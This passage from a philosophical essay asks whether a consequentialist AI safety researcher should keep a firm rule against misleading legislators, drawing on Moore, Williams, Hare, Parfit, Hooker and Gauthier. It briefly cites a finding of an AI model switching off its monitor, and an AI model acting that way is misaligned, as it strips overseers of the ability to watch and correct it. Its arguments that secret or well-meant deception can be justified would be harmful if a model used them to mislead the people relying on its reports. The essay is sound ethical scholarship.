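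The experiments give the researcher some reassurance. In the follow-up on the trapped soldier, participants placed about equal trust in people who recommended what he wanted, whether those people appealed to his wishes, the wrongness of killing or the reduction of suffering. Myers and Everett also describe work by Turpin and colleagues (2021), who found that utilitarian decision-makers seemed less predictable and less moral than others, but that the difference disappeared when they were made to seem more predictable. Perhaps the legislators would not mind the researcher's reasons so long as they knew what she would do.

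But then they have to know when she would break the rule. Suppose she holds a threshold rule and says openly that she would mislead people only to prevent a disaster. A bank can rely on this when she applies for a mortgage. But the legislators know she thinks human extinction may depend on what they decide about AI, so they can't rely on it when she briefs them, which is when she most needs to be believed.

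This argument for a firmer rule holds even if she recognises disasters perfectly, because legislators who can't check her judgement would still have to allow for the possibility that she was exaggerating. If she wants them to take her word when the stakes are very large, her rule about briefings must hold even then. The rule need only cover people who rely on her for her results.

### One breach as a precedent

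Besides human ignorance, Moore gives another reason for keeping useful rules in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, which applies even to someone who can clearly see that breaking a rule would be best this time. If the breach has any influence as an example, he argues, it will tend to encourage breaches that are not for the best. Other people notice what it has in common with ordinary wrongdoing and overlook the special circumstances that justified it. A junior colleague who learns that the researcher exaggerated before a close vote may remember only that a respected scientist exaggerated.

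Moore even thought it was good to punish someone for an act that was right in the particular case but generally wrong. He argued that punishment influences conduct much more than example does, and that waiving it once would encourage others to do the same thing when it wasn't justified. He accepted that breaking a bad custom can set a good example, because it helps to weaken the custom.

He thought that a breach also affects the person who commits it, because anyone who approves of a generally wrong act once, however clear their intellect and feelings, becomes more likely to approve of it again in circumstances that don't justify it.

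A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose one justified lie makes the researcher 2 percentage points more likely to mislead people wrongly on each of 50 later occasions, and each wrongful lie loses 20 units of good:

0.02 × 50 × 20 = 20

On average, then, the justified lie leads to one extra wrongful lie. If the justified lie gains 10 units, she should keep her rule. If it gains 50, as on the good occasions in the earlier example, she should tell it, because the net gain is still 30. The precedent would cancel a gain of 50 only if it made her 5 percentage points more likely to mislead people on each later occasion.

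Other people's conduct can change the result. If ten colleagues hear about the lie, and each becomes 1 point more likely to mislead people wrongly on 50 occasions of their own, the extra cost is

10 × 0.01 × 50 × 20 = 100

The total cost is then 120, and a lie that gains 50 is no longer worth telling.

The researcher can include these losses in her estimate, so they don't by themselves give her a firm rule. They make justified breaches rarer, but a large enough gain still outweighs them unless the later lies would do comparable harm.

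### Personal rules and self-control

Nobody knows whether the right figure for someone like her is 2 points, 5 or none. But psychologists and economists have studied how one lapse affects the next in a related case, promises people make to themselves about things like smoking, saving and exercise. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent. Someone on a diet who eats one dessert gains little weight, but takes it as evidence that the diet will fail.

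In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a mathematical model of how personal rules support self-control. They assume that people are unsure how strong their willpower is and judge it by their past conduct, because they remember what they did better than how strongly they were tempted. A person who remembers giving in becomes less confident in her willpower and may not even try to resist next time. Fear of this gives her a reason to resist now, although nobody else enforces the rule.

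In the basic version, a person with weak willpower can have reason to resist only if

felt cost of resisting − benefit of resisting ≤ δ × λ × (V₁ − V₀)

Here V₁ is how well she can expect to do later if she remembers no lapse, and V₀ is how well she can expect to do if she remembers one. λ is the probability that she will remember giving in, and δ is the weight she gives to the future. Suppose the net discomfort of resisting is 6, V₁ − V₀ is 10 and δ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 9λ, so she has enough reason to resist only if she is at least two-thirds likely to remember giving in.

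Bénabou and Tirole found no study that tested this mechanism directly, but they cite a related experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001). Each participant preferred a smaller payment today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were further off. The experimenters then told the participants they would face the same immediate choice five times over several weeks and could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger, later payment. When the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46% switched, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference.

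The model also helps explain why a personal rule might need to be simple. Bénabou and Tirole let how hard it is to resist vary, so that a person sometimes has a good excuse for giving in. If she can later tell good excuses from bad ones, and is confident enough to begin with, she can follow a flexible rule that allows exceptions. If she can't tell them apart, a flexible rule leads her to lose some of her self-control, resist even when she shouldn't, or do both at different times. In some cases she does best with what they call a "bright line" rule, which accepts no excuses.

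If the researcher misleads a legislature, she will still know ten years later that she did, but she will find it much harder to establish how likely the lie was to succeed or how much depended on the vote. She could therefore excuse every such lie by saying that the stakes were enormous, and the excuse would be hard to check. This favours a firm rule against misleading anyone in her briefings, even if she can see clearly today that the present case is exceptional.

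Bright lines also have drawbacks. Bénabou and Tirole compare some people who never make exceptions to misers and workaholics, who are so afraid of seeming weak to themselves that they refuse things that would do them good. A rule without exceptions can also collapse after one failure. Bénabou and Tirole quote Baumeister and colleagues, who call this "lapse-activated snowballing". A researcher who believed that a single exaggeration made her a liar might give up on accuracy after the first one. She would do better to correct the record and keep following the rule.

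The comparison with dieting is imperfect because Bénabou and Tirole's dieter gives in to an impulse against his own long-term interests, whereas the researcher would lie because she had concluded that lying was for the best. If she remembers the lie as a hard choice that she made well, it need not reduce her confidence. But then Moore's worry applies, since she may be more willing to make the same choice again.

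### Secret breaches

A lie that nobody discovers can't set an example for colleagues or damage the researcher's reputation, but she can seldom be sure that nobody will discover it. Christiano doubts that a small chance of discovery is much safer than a large one. If Alice has a 50% chance of detecting one kind of bad behaviour by Bob and a 5% chance of detecting another, he expects her to react about ten times as strongly when she detects the second. To deter something she detects a tenth as often, she needs a penalty ten times as large. She also has about a tenth as much evidence of how people behave when they are unlikely to be caught, so she learns more from each discovery. People also tend to think that unobserved behaviour shows a person's real character.

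If discovery costs Bob 10 units in the first case and 100 in the second, his expected cost is the same:

0.5 × 10 = 0.05 × 100 = 5

The factor of ten is only Christiano's estimate, and Alice might not react that strongly. If Bob's behaviour is undetectable, the expected loss is zero. Christiano replies that there are extremely few cases in which nobody could find out what Bob did, infer it from his manner or predict it from what they know of people like him.

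A researcher who lies in perfect secrecy still knows that she lied. With the figures used above, her own later conduct still accounts for a loss of 20 units, though the loss of 100 from her colleagues' conduct disappears. Secrecy may also weaken her self-control. Nobody else can remind her of the lie, so she may find it easier to forget or explain away. In the numerical example of Bénabou and Tirole's condition, if the chance of remembering a lapse falls from 90% to 50%, the right-hand side falls from 8.1 to 4.5. That is less than the net felt cost of 6, so the prospect of remembering no longer gives her enough reason to resist. Bénabou and Tirole note that behaviour therapists see impulsive behaviour decrease when patients keep a record of it. A researcher who wrote down each simplification she made in a briefing, and why, would find it harder to forget the doubtful ones.

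Even after she has allowed for all this, a secret lie may still have the best consequences. The legislators already trust her, and an undetectable lie will not change that. She had good reason to become someone who would not tell it, because people who judge character reasonably well will rely more on such a person. But that benefit no longer depends on what she does, so the lie is the right act by the act consequentialist's criterion. The usefulness of her disposition counts against lying only if it can be rational to act on a disposition because it was rational to acquire it, as the philosopher David Gauthier argued about dispositions to cooperate.

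## Can one person think at both levels?

The researcher has good reasons to be someone who never misleads the people she briefs, but she knows what those reasons are. Williams and Mackie doubted that anyone can hold a moral commitment firmly while thinking of it as a useful device. If they were right, understanding why her rule is useful may weaken her commitment to it, and she may then lose its benefits.

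### Two ways of seeing a briefing

Williams, a British philosopher and former pupil of Hare's, made the objection in a 1988 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that a person's moral responses "constitute a way of seeing the situation" and are not "merely a black-box mechanism" for getting good results in confusing conditions. He argued that nobody can see a situation that way and the archangel's way at once.

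When the researcher drafts her briefing as an honest person would, she thinks of the legislators as people who trust her and whom she would be cheating if she called the model's behaviour routine. An archangel would care only about satisfying as many preferences as possible, and would treat the legislators' trust and her reluctance to abuse it as two of the many causes that affect the total. She could easily keep two facts or two aims in mind at once. It is harder to feel that cheating these people is out of the question while regarding that feeling as something she trained into herself because it is useful.

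The encyclopedia's entry on Hare also attributes to Williams and Mackie an objection about the content of intuitive principles. A navigator can use approximate tables and correct his position when he has time, but "Never mislead people" is absolute, and no absolute ban on misleading people amounts to doing the most good. When the researcher thinks critically, she can approve of accepting the principle but can't agree with it, because she believes that misleading people is occasionally right. This may not matter on an ordinary day, but it does when a vote is close, because she then asks herself whether the principle is true of this case.

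A principle would protect her poorly if she regarded it only as a useful guide. The entry calls a mere rule of thumb "a paper shield against temptation", and Williams had explained the weakness in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973). He compared rules of thumb with a company's routine for handling gas bills. If it costs £5 to take a bill out of the routine and examine it, and an error on the bill would lose the company £2, the company does better to send the bill unchecked. But once a clerk has examined the bill and found the error, the £5 is already spent, and sending the bill uncorrected would lose the company another £2. The researcher is in the clerk's position once she has done her calculation.

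### Hare's commander

Hare, who had been an artillery officer in the Second World War, answered the objection in *Moral Thinking*. He said that a commander in battle can think at the same time about the details of his tactics, the overall aim of victory, and the principles he learned in training, such as concentrating his forces. Hare thought it was no harder to do critical and intuitive thinking together.

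The researcher can do what the commander does. While she drafts, she can think about the wording of a sentence, the risk she wants to reduce and her principle about misleading people. But the commander's principles are advice about how to win. If he sees that he would win by dividing his forces, he divides them, and if he is right he has nothing to regret. As the Stanford entry points out, the comparison clearly holds for rules of thumb, but Hare denied that moral principles are rules of thumb, because people feel compunction about breaking them.

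A harder test would be a commander who has agreed to a truce and sees that he could win by breaking it that night. Many officers would refuse while still remembering that they wanted to win, but probably because they think it wrong to break their word whatever it achieves. Hare needs an officer who refuses while believing that truces matter only for their results and that breaking this one would have better results, and the commander in his example never faces that choice.

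In *Hare and Moral Thinking*, a thesis on Hare's book, Lebon calls the dispute about rules of thumb largely verbal, since everyone agrees that simple moral rules sometimes conflict and that people then need a way to choose between them. The difference is more than verbal for the researcher, because it determines whether she exaggerates.

The Stanford entry offers Hare some help. A man who can save his father only by lying may be sure that he has to lie and still think the lie is bad. He then needs a concept of badness that still matters to him even though it doesn't settle what he should do. Hare allowed that "ought" changes meaning at the intuitive level, where other considerations can override it, and the entry suggests that he could have allowed new concepts as well. The researcher could then sincerely think both that overstating the finding would be for the best and that it would be shabby.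 This combines the two levels in one mind, but if the thought that it would be shabby never settles what she does, it explains only why she would feel bad about exaggerating.

Hare would find anything firmer harder to explain, because he treats "ought" judgements as prescriptions. If she sincerely judges at the critical level that she ought to overstate the finding, but keeps her rule while fully aware of that judgement, she resembles a weak-willed person who fails to do what he thinks he ought to do. Hare first explained weakness of will by saying that such people may be psychologically unable to act on their judgement, or may not be using "ought" in its full sense. In a late article he allowed that some cases might involve something like Plato's division of the soul into parts. A defender of firm rules would presumably prefer a less drastic division.

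### Reasoning in advance

The researcher could separate the levels in time, thinking critically on quiet days and intuitively when a legislator's aide phones. Levy (1994) considers this answer in a note to *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism*. The person would be vividly aware of half the contradiction when thinking critically and of the other half when thinking intuitively, but never of both at once. Levy says that even if this worked, it would be "a sort of mystification".

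Railton is less troubled by people who don't keep everything in mind at once. He says a sophisticated consequentialist can fully recognise why she is developing a disposition without being preoccupied by it, since preoccupation with anything interferes with normal thought. For example, a self-conscious man who keeps wondering how to act at parties will be awkward, and he can learn to stop wondering without hiding anything from himself. Railton thinks people "shuttle back and forth" between more and less personal standpoints, and that both are important to them.

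Williams had denied that this works for spontaneity. He thought nobody could be genuinely uncalculating and also reassure himself that being so was for the best. Railton's tennis player, who knows his devotion to the game helps him win, seems to be a counterexample, but a limited one, because his two aims seldom conflict when playing with devotion is how he wins. The researcher needs a disposition to be honest that lasts even when she thinks dishonesty would produce a better result, and the tennis player's example doesn't show that hers would last.

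Suppose that on the night before the vote, a colleague reminds her that she adopted her rule because it does the most good, and adds that tonight it won't. If she remembers only that the rule is useful, she has no answer. But she had also worked out that her verdicts in favour of misleading people were right only one time in six in the example of the 100 occasions. And she had expected to face a close vote, an important law and a colleague with a good argument one day. Unlike the clerk, who has found an actual error on the gas bill, she has found an apparent error in her rule, and these usually turn out not to be errors. Remembering this gives her a reason to distrust tonight's calculation.

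A rule that guards against her own mistakes can therefore still be useful to her after she has understood it and done the calculation, unlike a rule that only saves time. The memory helps less if the possible gain is large enough to justify acting on one chance in six. It doesn't help at all if she is certain that this case is the exception.

Williams could reply that she still acts honestly but no longer sees the situation as an honest person would, since she is thinking about her error rate and not about the people she would be cheating. Legislators might mind this less than Linda would. But thinking about those people also has a practical use. A researcher who sees her readers as people she could cheat will notice that a true sentence about the model switching off its monitor would mislead them if she left out how rarely it happened. If she thinks of her rule as a device for controlling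 herself, she may be more inclined to ask what it strictly forbids. She probably does best to think normally about the readers she could mislead, and to keep the argument about error for when she wavers.

### Forgetting the theory

The researcher could end the division by ceasing to be a consequentialist. Williams thought people had good utilitarian reasons to stop thinking as utilitarians. He imagined a conflict between a utilitarian and an opponent who knows how she thinks. The utilitarian always takes the least bad action that prevents the worst outcome, so the opponent raises the stakes and she has to respond again. She can justify each step, but the result is a disaster. In the researcher's field, a lobbyist for AI developers might play down findings, safety groups might exaggerate them to compensate, and the lobbyist might then play them down further, until legislators believed nobody.

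To prevent this, Williams argued, people need an upbringing that teaches them not to see such situations in a utilitarian way, so that their response falls "firmly and reliably short" of what utilitarian reasoning would require. He concluded that utilitarianism's fate is "to usher itself from the scene". But he did not mean that people should keep to one fixed limit whatever the threat, so his argument supports something closer to a threshold rule than to an absolute one.

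Railton's demon, who punishes humanity for departing from Kantian morality, is an extreme case of this. Railton used it to distinguish the conditions under which an ethical theory is true from those under which people should accept it. Williams thought that if utilitarianism had no influence on how anyone decided anything, what remained would not be worth calling utilitarianism. He left open whether this would make the theory unacceptable or only mean that nobody ought to accept it. With Railton's distinction, a consequentialist can say that the theory is true in the demon's world even though nobody there ought to accept it, because accepting it would have bad results.

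Some philosophers answer that ethics differs from other subjects because people must always be able to recognise a true ethical theory and teach it openly without violating it. Railton thinks this publicity condition begs the question, because it would exempt the acts of adopting and teaching ethical theories from judgement by their results. He adds that no way of deciding is safe in every possible world, since a different demon might increase abuse and manipulation whenever people followed Kant's categorical imperative.

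Even so, the researcher shouldn't try to forget the theory. She can't do it at will, and if she succeeded she would no longer be a consequentialist with a firm rule. She would also find it harder to tell when the rule needed revision. If the demon went away, Kantians who had erased consequentialism from human memory would have no reason to ask whether some other morality might now do more good.

### One morality for the few and another for the many

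Sidgwick considered an arrangement of that kind in *The Methods of Ethics*. Pomona College's course handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints passages in which he imagined a utilitarian who knows of a justified exception to an ordinary rule but fears that announcing it would weaken the rule. Sidgwick thought it may then be right to do something and recommend it privately, even though it would be wrong to advocate it openly. He also thought it may be right to teach one set of people what it would be wrong to teach another. He admitted that ordinary people reject such ideas, and he thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for them to keep doing so. He published the opinion that secrecy can make an act right, although he concluded that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

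Philosophers call a moral theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, some people ought not to believe it and rely on it. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, distinguishes such theories from indirect ones like Hare's, which let everyone believe the truth about right and wrong. Hare's theory therefore doesn't require one group to keep secrets from another.

Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism". Peter Singer explains the phrase in an interview reprinted as *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, Bet On It. Singer says Williams had in mind British colonial officials who brought up the local people to believe in simple rules but secretly broke those rules themselves when they thought it was for the general good.

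Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Singer agrees that the officials' belief in their own superiority is objectionable, but says that esoteric morality doesn't depend on it. Anyone might face a situation where breaking a rule would do good only if others never heard about it. Their hardest example, which Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, is a surgeon who could kill a patient during a delicate brain operation and use his organs to save four other people, without arousing suspicion. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing him would be right in those exact circumstances. They think it seems unacceptable because it belongs to a rare class of acts that are right only in perfect secrecy, and they say nobody should recommend it to others. Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, that they also accept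 strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

Defending secrecy in public can make people doubt what the defender says. Caplan had debated Singer and noticed that Singer asked people to give about 10% of their income to the poor, far less than his early work required. After reading the 2010 paper, Caplan decided that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation. Singer said in the interview that a 10% guideline could be an example of esoteric morality if asking for less raised more money, and that he would give the full answer to anyone who questioned it. He also said he hadn't endorsed that figure in recent years.

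Cholbi thinks most of the usual objections to esoteric theories are weak. To critics who say it is wrong to deceive people about morality, a consequentialist can reply that it usually is, but not always. If they object that it is unfair to blame people for breaking standards they have never heard of, she can decline to blame those people. Cholbi's own objection is about evidence. Every moral theory imposes burdens, and the people who bear them are usually the best judges of how heavy they are. Anyone trying to justify the theory therefore has to consult these people, who can't judge its burdens properly without seeing the rest of it. The researcher has a similar problem if she decides on her own that misleading the legislators would do them little harm. They could tell her how much they would mind, but she can't ask them without revealing the exaggeration.

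### Keeping a secret from oneself

With a personal rule, the same person would have to be both the governor and the governed. Williams described this difficulty in 1973, using the example of blame. People respond badly to blame they think is unfair, so they have to consider whether it is justified. If the people blaming them care only about whether blame works, they can't be open about what they are doing. If a man believes this account of blame, the lack of openness "stands between the man and himself", and it is hard to see how he can blame himself.

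The researcher's guilt about misleading people helps keep her honest. Suppose she has told a lie that she thinks was for the best. If she regards guilt only as a means of improving her conduct, she has a reason to talk herself out of feeling guilty, and she may feel less guilt next time.

In *The point of view of the universe*, an essay on Sidgwick, Williams (2009) traces esoteric morality to a gap between the impartial justification of people's dispositions and the dispositions that make them who they are. A colonial governor can live with that gap because he can keep his reasoning secret from the people he governs. The researcher can't hide her reasoning from herself, since she may remember on the night before a vote what she worked out on a quiet day. Singer's milder kind of secrecy wouldn't help her either, because he would explain the 10% guideline to anyone who questioned it, and she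 questions her own rule when she is tempted.

She could try to convince herself that misleading people is always wrong. But then her honesty would depend on a belief she had once thought false, and she would have to avoid thinking clearly about the subject in case she noticed this. To avoid deceiving herself or forgetting her theory, she needs a rule she can keep while knowing exactly why she has it.

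### How much division a firm rule needs

Eggleston argued that nearly every moral theory would become esoteric in some emergency, because nearly all of them tell people to avert disasters, and averting one might require some people to stop reasoning in the theory's terms. Cholbi replies that people who all believe a theory can agree openly, without deceiving anyone, that some of them will reason differently, much as a constitution can allow a president to suspend parts of it in a crisis. The researcher can likewise decide not to settle what goes in a briefing by calculating, and still remember that she decided this because of the results.

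She can also answer the objection about what her principle says by holding her rule as a resolution not to mislead people who rely on her for her results, rather than as a belief that misleading people is always wrong. A resolution is neither true nor false, so it doesn't contradict her belief that misleading someone is occasionally right. But keeping it may one day lead her, like Juan, to do something she believes is wrong by her own criterion.

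A firm rule held in this way requires her to attend to different things at different times, and not to let one evening's calculation reopen what she decided when she was calm, but it doesn't require two sets of beliefs. Firmness may even reduce the division between the two levels. Williams pointed out that people with rules of thumb have to watch for signs that a case is exceptional. A researcher with such a rule would therefore have to consider every briefing at both levels, whereas with a firm rule she can mostly stop checking for exceptions.

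Ordinary people can follow a rule firmly without forgetting what it is for. A football referee may know that the offside rule exists to make matches better, and may even want to change it, but when a striker scores from an offside position, he doesn't ask whether letting the goal stand would make this match better. A teacher may be sure that a student with 39 marks deserves to pass, and know that somebody chose the pass mark of 40 for convenience, but still fail the student.

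But they have help that the researcher lacks. Thousands of people would notice if the referee ignored an obvious offside, but nobody may ever find out about the researcher's exaggeration. The referee also gives up very little by disallowing one goal. The researcher may believe that millions of lives depend on the vote, and if she pictures those people vividly, she will find it hard to keep seeing the briefing as a matter of being honest with a committee. Williams's objection is strongest here. She might still keep her rule, since people sometimes refuse to do what they think is for the best, as the officer who honours his truce might. It is less clear that she would have a reason to keep it, because she would believe that breaking it would better achieve everything it was for.

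## Is it rational to keep the rule when breaking it seems best?

On the night before the vote, the researcher may manage to keep her rule against misleading people while remembering exactly why she adopted it. But she adopted it for its results, and she now believes that breaking it would have better results. Four premises, each plausible by itself, seem to show that she would be irrational to keep it:

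1. An act is right only if no alternative has better expected results.
2. The researcher believes that overstating the finding would have better expected results than anything else she could do.
3. She is able to overstate it.
4. A rational person does what she believes to be right, if she can.

As an act consequentialist, she accepts premise 1, which together with premise 2 commits her to thinking that an accurate briefing would be wrong. Premises 3 and 4 then imply that she will overstate the finding if she is rational. Premise 3 is hard to deny, since nobody is stopping her and overstating the finding would take only a few words. Anyone who thinks she can rationally keep the rule has to reject or qualify one of the other premises, and philosophers have tried this with each of them.

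### Smart's case for breaking the rule

Smart thought we should break a rule when doing so would be best, and anyone who disagrees has to answer his charge of "rule-worship". He imagined promising a friend, who is dying on a desert island, to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone else's faith in promises. Smart thought the hospital should get the money, even though breaking the promise might slightly weaken his own habit of keeping promises and he would feel uncomfortable when he had to lie about what his friend wanted.

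A defender of the rule might answer that keeping promises usually has the best results. Smart did not see why that was a reason to keep a promise when breaking it would have better results. He compared this to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers had been picked. The defender might also answer that it is better for everybody to keep promises than for nobody to. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart replied that these are not the only possibilities, since some people can keep a rule while others break it.

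Smart conceded that he was "pretty sure" he would keep the promise in practice, and that other people could rationally condemn him if they found out he had broken it. But he thought neither his habits nor the usefulness of blaming him settled what he ought to do. He also aimed his charge only at people who have already allowed for their own fallibility and bias. He wrote that a man deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, and so may do better to trust conventional morality.

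### Doubting the calculation

This second concession suggests rejecting premise 2. If only one in six of the researcher's verdicts in favour of misleading people is right, she should not believe her latest one. Overstating the finding may still seem best to her, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Once she allows for her error rate, she can accept the other three premises and conclude that she should be accurate.

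A rule defended this way is firm only up to a point. On the earlier figures, she should break it for a gain above 100, or for a smaller gain if she has good evidence that her judgement is unusually reliable this time.

The obvious objection is that this doesn't address premise 2, which already describes what she believes after allowing for her mistakes. Smart asked what good reason there could then be for keeping the rule. The best reply uses Yudkowsky's point that a correction for bias can itself be biased, so people are seldom entitled to believe that breaking the rule is best, even after allowing for their mistakes. That makes the puzzle rarer but doesn't solve it for a researcher who is entitled to be sure.

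### Acting wrongly from a disposition worth having

Premise 4 is about rational people, but a rational person might sometimes act irrationally. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that an armed robber threatens to shoot Parfit's children one by one unless he hands over the gold in his safe. Handing it over would be irrational, because the robber would probably kill the family to stop them identifying his car. Ignoring the threat would also be irrational. Parfit takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that he is in agony and asks the man to go on. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. It was rational for Parfit to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

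Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", and he calls the moral equivalent "blameless wrongdoing". His example is Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. Like Juan visiting Linda, she acts wrongly by her own consequentialist standard, but from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit also applies the idea to something closer to a rule. He imagines that Clare correctly believes that killing him would make the outcome better, but refrains because she is strongly disposed not to kill. It is better for people to have this disposition, because those who want someone dead easily convince themselves that the death would be for the best. Clare again acts wrongly, but this doesn't make her a bad person.

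On this view, the researcher's accurate briefing is wrong, as the puzzle implies, but she can give it and still be a rational person. Parfit thought that a disposition not to kill should give way only when killing would make the outcome very much better, and that similar but weaker claims apply to deception. This gives her something like a threshold rule, with a lower threshold for lying than for killing.

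Someone might object that the researcher doesn't have to act wrongly, since she is free to overstate the finding. Parfit answers with the example of Kate, who works on her books until she is exhausted and depressed. Kate could stop if she wanted to, but she would want to only if she cared much less about the books, and her life would then be worse on the whole. Parfit says that if she could stop by an effort of will, she is irrational only in a weak sense, because the effort would be very hard. This defence is less convincing for the researcher, because many honest people could bring themselves to type one misleading sentence, while a parent would find it almost impossible to let her child die to save several strangers.

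Parfit's answer is also of little use to someone who is still deciding. If the researcher consults it on the night before the vote, she learns that giving the accurate briefing would be wrong and that nobody should blame her for it. Even if a good disposition is supposed to work without consulting a theory, she is already asking whether to keep her rule, and being blameless for keeping it gives her no reason to do so.

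### Changing what makes an act right

It seems odd to call the accurate briefing wrong if it comes from the best disposition she could have. Hooker thinks it can be problematic to tell people to decide mainly by rules but give rules no part in determining what is right. One response is to reject premise 1.

In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) gives the example of Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack is so absorbed that he stays all day instead of only the morning, misses dinner and has to drive for hours at night, which he hates. He knows the carvings on the choir screen aren't worth the delay, so by an act utilitarian's standard he is wrong to linger over them. But if he had cared more about using his time well, he would have enjoyed the whole visit much less.

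An act utilitarian who approves of Jack's motives has to say that it is often better not even to try to do what one ought. Adams thought "ought" then loses the seriousness people expect of a moral obligation. He found conscience utilitarianism more attractive. The most useful kind of conscience would let Jack linger, but would object to shoplifting and petty lies even if they did only slight harm.

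Adams left open whether the most useful conscience would also object to a lie that had the best results. If it would, the researcher is right to brief the legislators accurately. Her poor record at spotting justified lies and the legislators' need to rely on her suggest that a useful conscience would object to such lies. But Adams didn't argue for this, and the most useful conscience might make an exception for a very large gain.

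Parfit denies that an act can be right merely because it is right to have the disposition behind it. He imagines an enemy who will kill his children unless Parfit lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The enemy will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes. Parfit ought to agree, although he knows he will then be disposed to help with the crimes to save his career. Losing that disposition would also be wrong, because the enemy would kill the children if Parfit gave up his career. Yet he acts wrongly each time he helps. Adams has a good reply, since he makes rightness depend on what a useful conscience demands and not on every useful disposition, and Parfit's conscience still condemns the crimes.

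Hooker holds that whether an act is right depends on the code of rules whose widespread internalisation would have the greatest expected value. Driver (2002), reviewing *Ideal Code, Real World*, explains that value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and that Hooker counts the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. If the code forbids misleading those who rely on one's reports, the accurate briefing is right even when a lie would do more good. The researcher then has a threshold rule, because Hooker's code also contains an exception for disasters.

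Railton rejected rule consequentialism because it could require people to follow the best rules even when hardly anyone else accepted them and following them would be devastating. He thought this no more plausible than the demand to do justice though the heavens fall. Hooker's disaster exception answers this objection in the most extreme cases, but Robert Card complains in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that Hooker doesn't explain precisely how it fits the rest of his theory.

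Another objection is that such a theory collapses into act consequentialism. David Lyons argued, as *Utilitarianism For and Against* summarises him, that if breaking a rule has the best results in some circumstances, the rule would be better with an exception for them. Once every such exception is added, the rules will require exactly what an act utilitarian would do. Smart went further and thought the only adequate rule would be "maximize probable benefit", because no finite list of exceptions could cover every unforeseen case.

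This argument works against a theory that chooses rules by their observance utility, but Hooker's test is closer to acceptance utility. On the researcher's 100 occasions, the permissive principle had the higher observance utility but the lower acceptance utility. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* points out that even act consequentialism might not be the best theory for people to accept, depending partly on whether accepting it means consciously trying to use it.

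Hooker's defence therefore depends on complicated rules being hard to teach. If a new technology made them easy to internalise, the best code could contain many more exceptions. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes a later version of the theory that leaves out generations born after any such development.

Even if the theory doesn't collapse, critics call it incoherent to choose rules for the good they do and then forbid an act that does more good. Hooker replies that his theory includes no general commitment to maximising the good. He says its best support is that it fits and connects our moral convictions better than its rivals do. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, accepts this reply but restates the objection. If good results give people moral reasons, and better results give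 them stronger ones, the researcher may have most moral reason to do what Hooker's theory forbids. Rajczi thinks this is a serious drawback to weigh against the problems of rival theories, not an immediate refutation.

The researcher can't use Hooker's reply while she thinks that only results ultimately matter. She also can't justify switching to his theory by pointing out that believing it would make her more reliable. Parfit's argument about self-interest applies here too. If act consequentialism is true, a theory that contradicts it is false, however useful it is to believe. If act consequentialism is false, the fact that it recommends believing another theory is no evidence for that theory.

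### Treating the act as part of a plan

The researcher could instead keep her criterion of rightness and deny that rationality should be judged one act at a time. Adams credits the American philosopher Gregory Kavka with observing that intending to retaliate if attacked can be useful even when retaliating would not be. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka made this into a problem about rational choice. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

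Tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, because you will either have the money already or have missed it. Since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention to drink. Kavka concluded that people can't intend to do something just because the intention would be useful, and that they also need a reason to do it.

The researcher is in a similar position if no one could detect her lie. She already has the legislators' trust, just as the money is already in the bank, and giving the accurate briefing corresponds to drinking the toxin.

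David Gauthier thought that a rational person could drink. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to keep agreements, it is rational to act on it. Parfit had already given a counterexample to this kind of inference. You and Parfit share a desert island, and you force him to work for you by threatening to blow it up. He frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats and letting you see the change. One day you forget that he has changed, and threaten to blow up the island unless he hands over a coconut. He knows that you always carry out your threats, but he refuses, and you both die. It was rational for him to become someone who ignores threats, because this was very likely to free him, but it was not rational to refuse to hand over the coconut.

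Gauthier later changed his test, arguing in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Under this test, you should drink the toxin, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Parfit should hand over the coconut, because being blown up is worse than a servitude in which life is still worth living.

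Gauthier was writing about people pursuing their own aims, but the researcher can apply his test to the general good. Suppose she is certain that this is one of the two occasions in 100 on which misleading people is best. If she had never adopted her rule, the two useful lies and ten harmful ones would have produced a net loss of 100 over her career. With the rule she ends at zero, so by Gauthier's test she should give the accurate briefing. If this lie would gain G instead of 50, her total without the rule would be G − 150. Keeping the rule therefore fails the test once G exceeds 150, which makes hers a threshold rule. Legislators who knew this would have less reason to trust her when the stakes were high, much as Parfit's captor would have less reason to free someone who gave in to serious threats.

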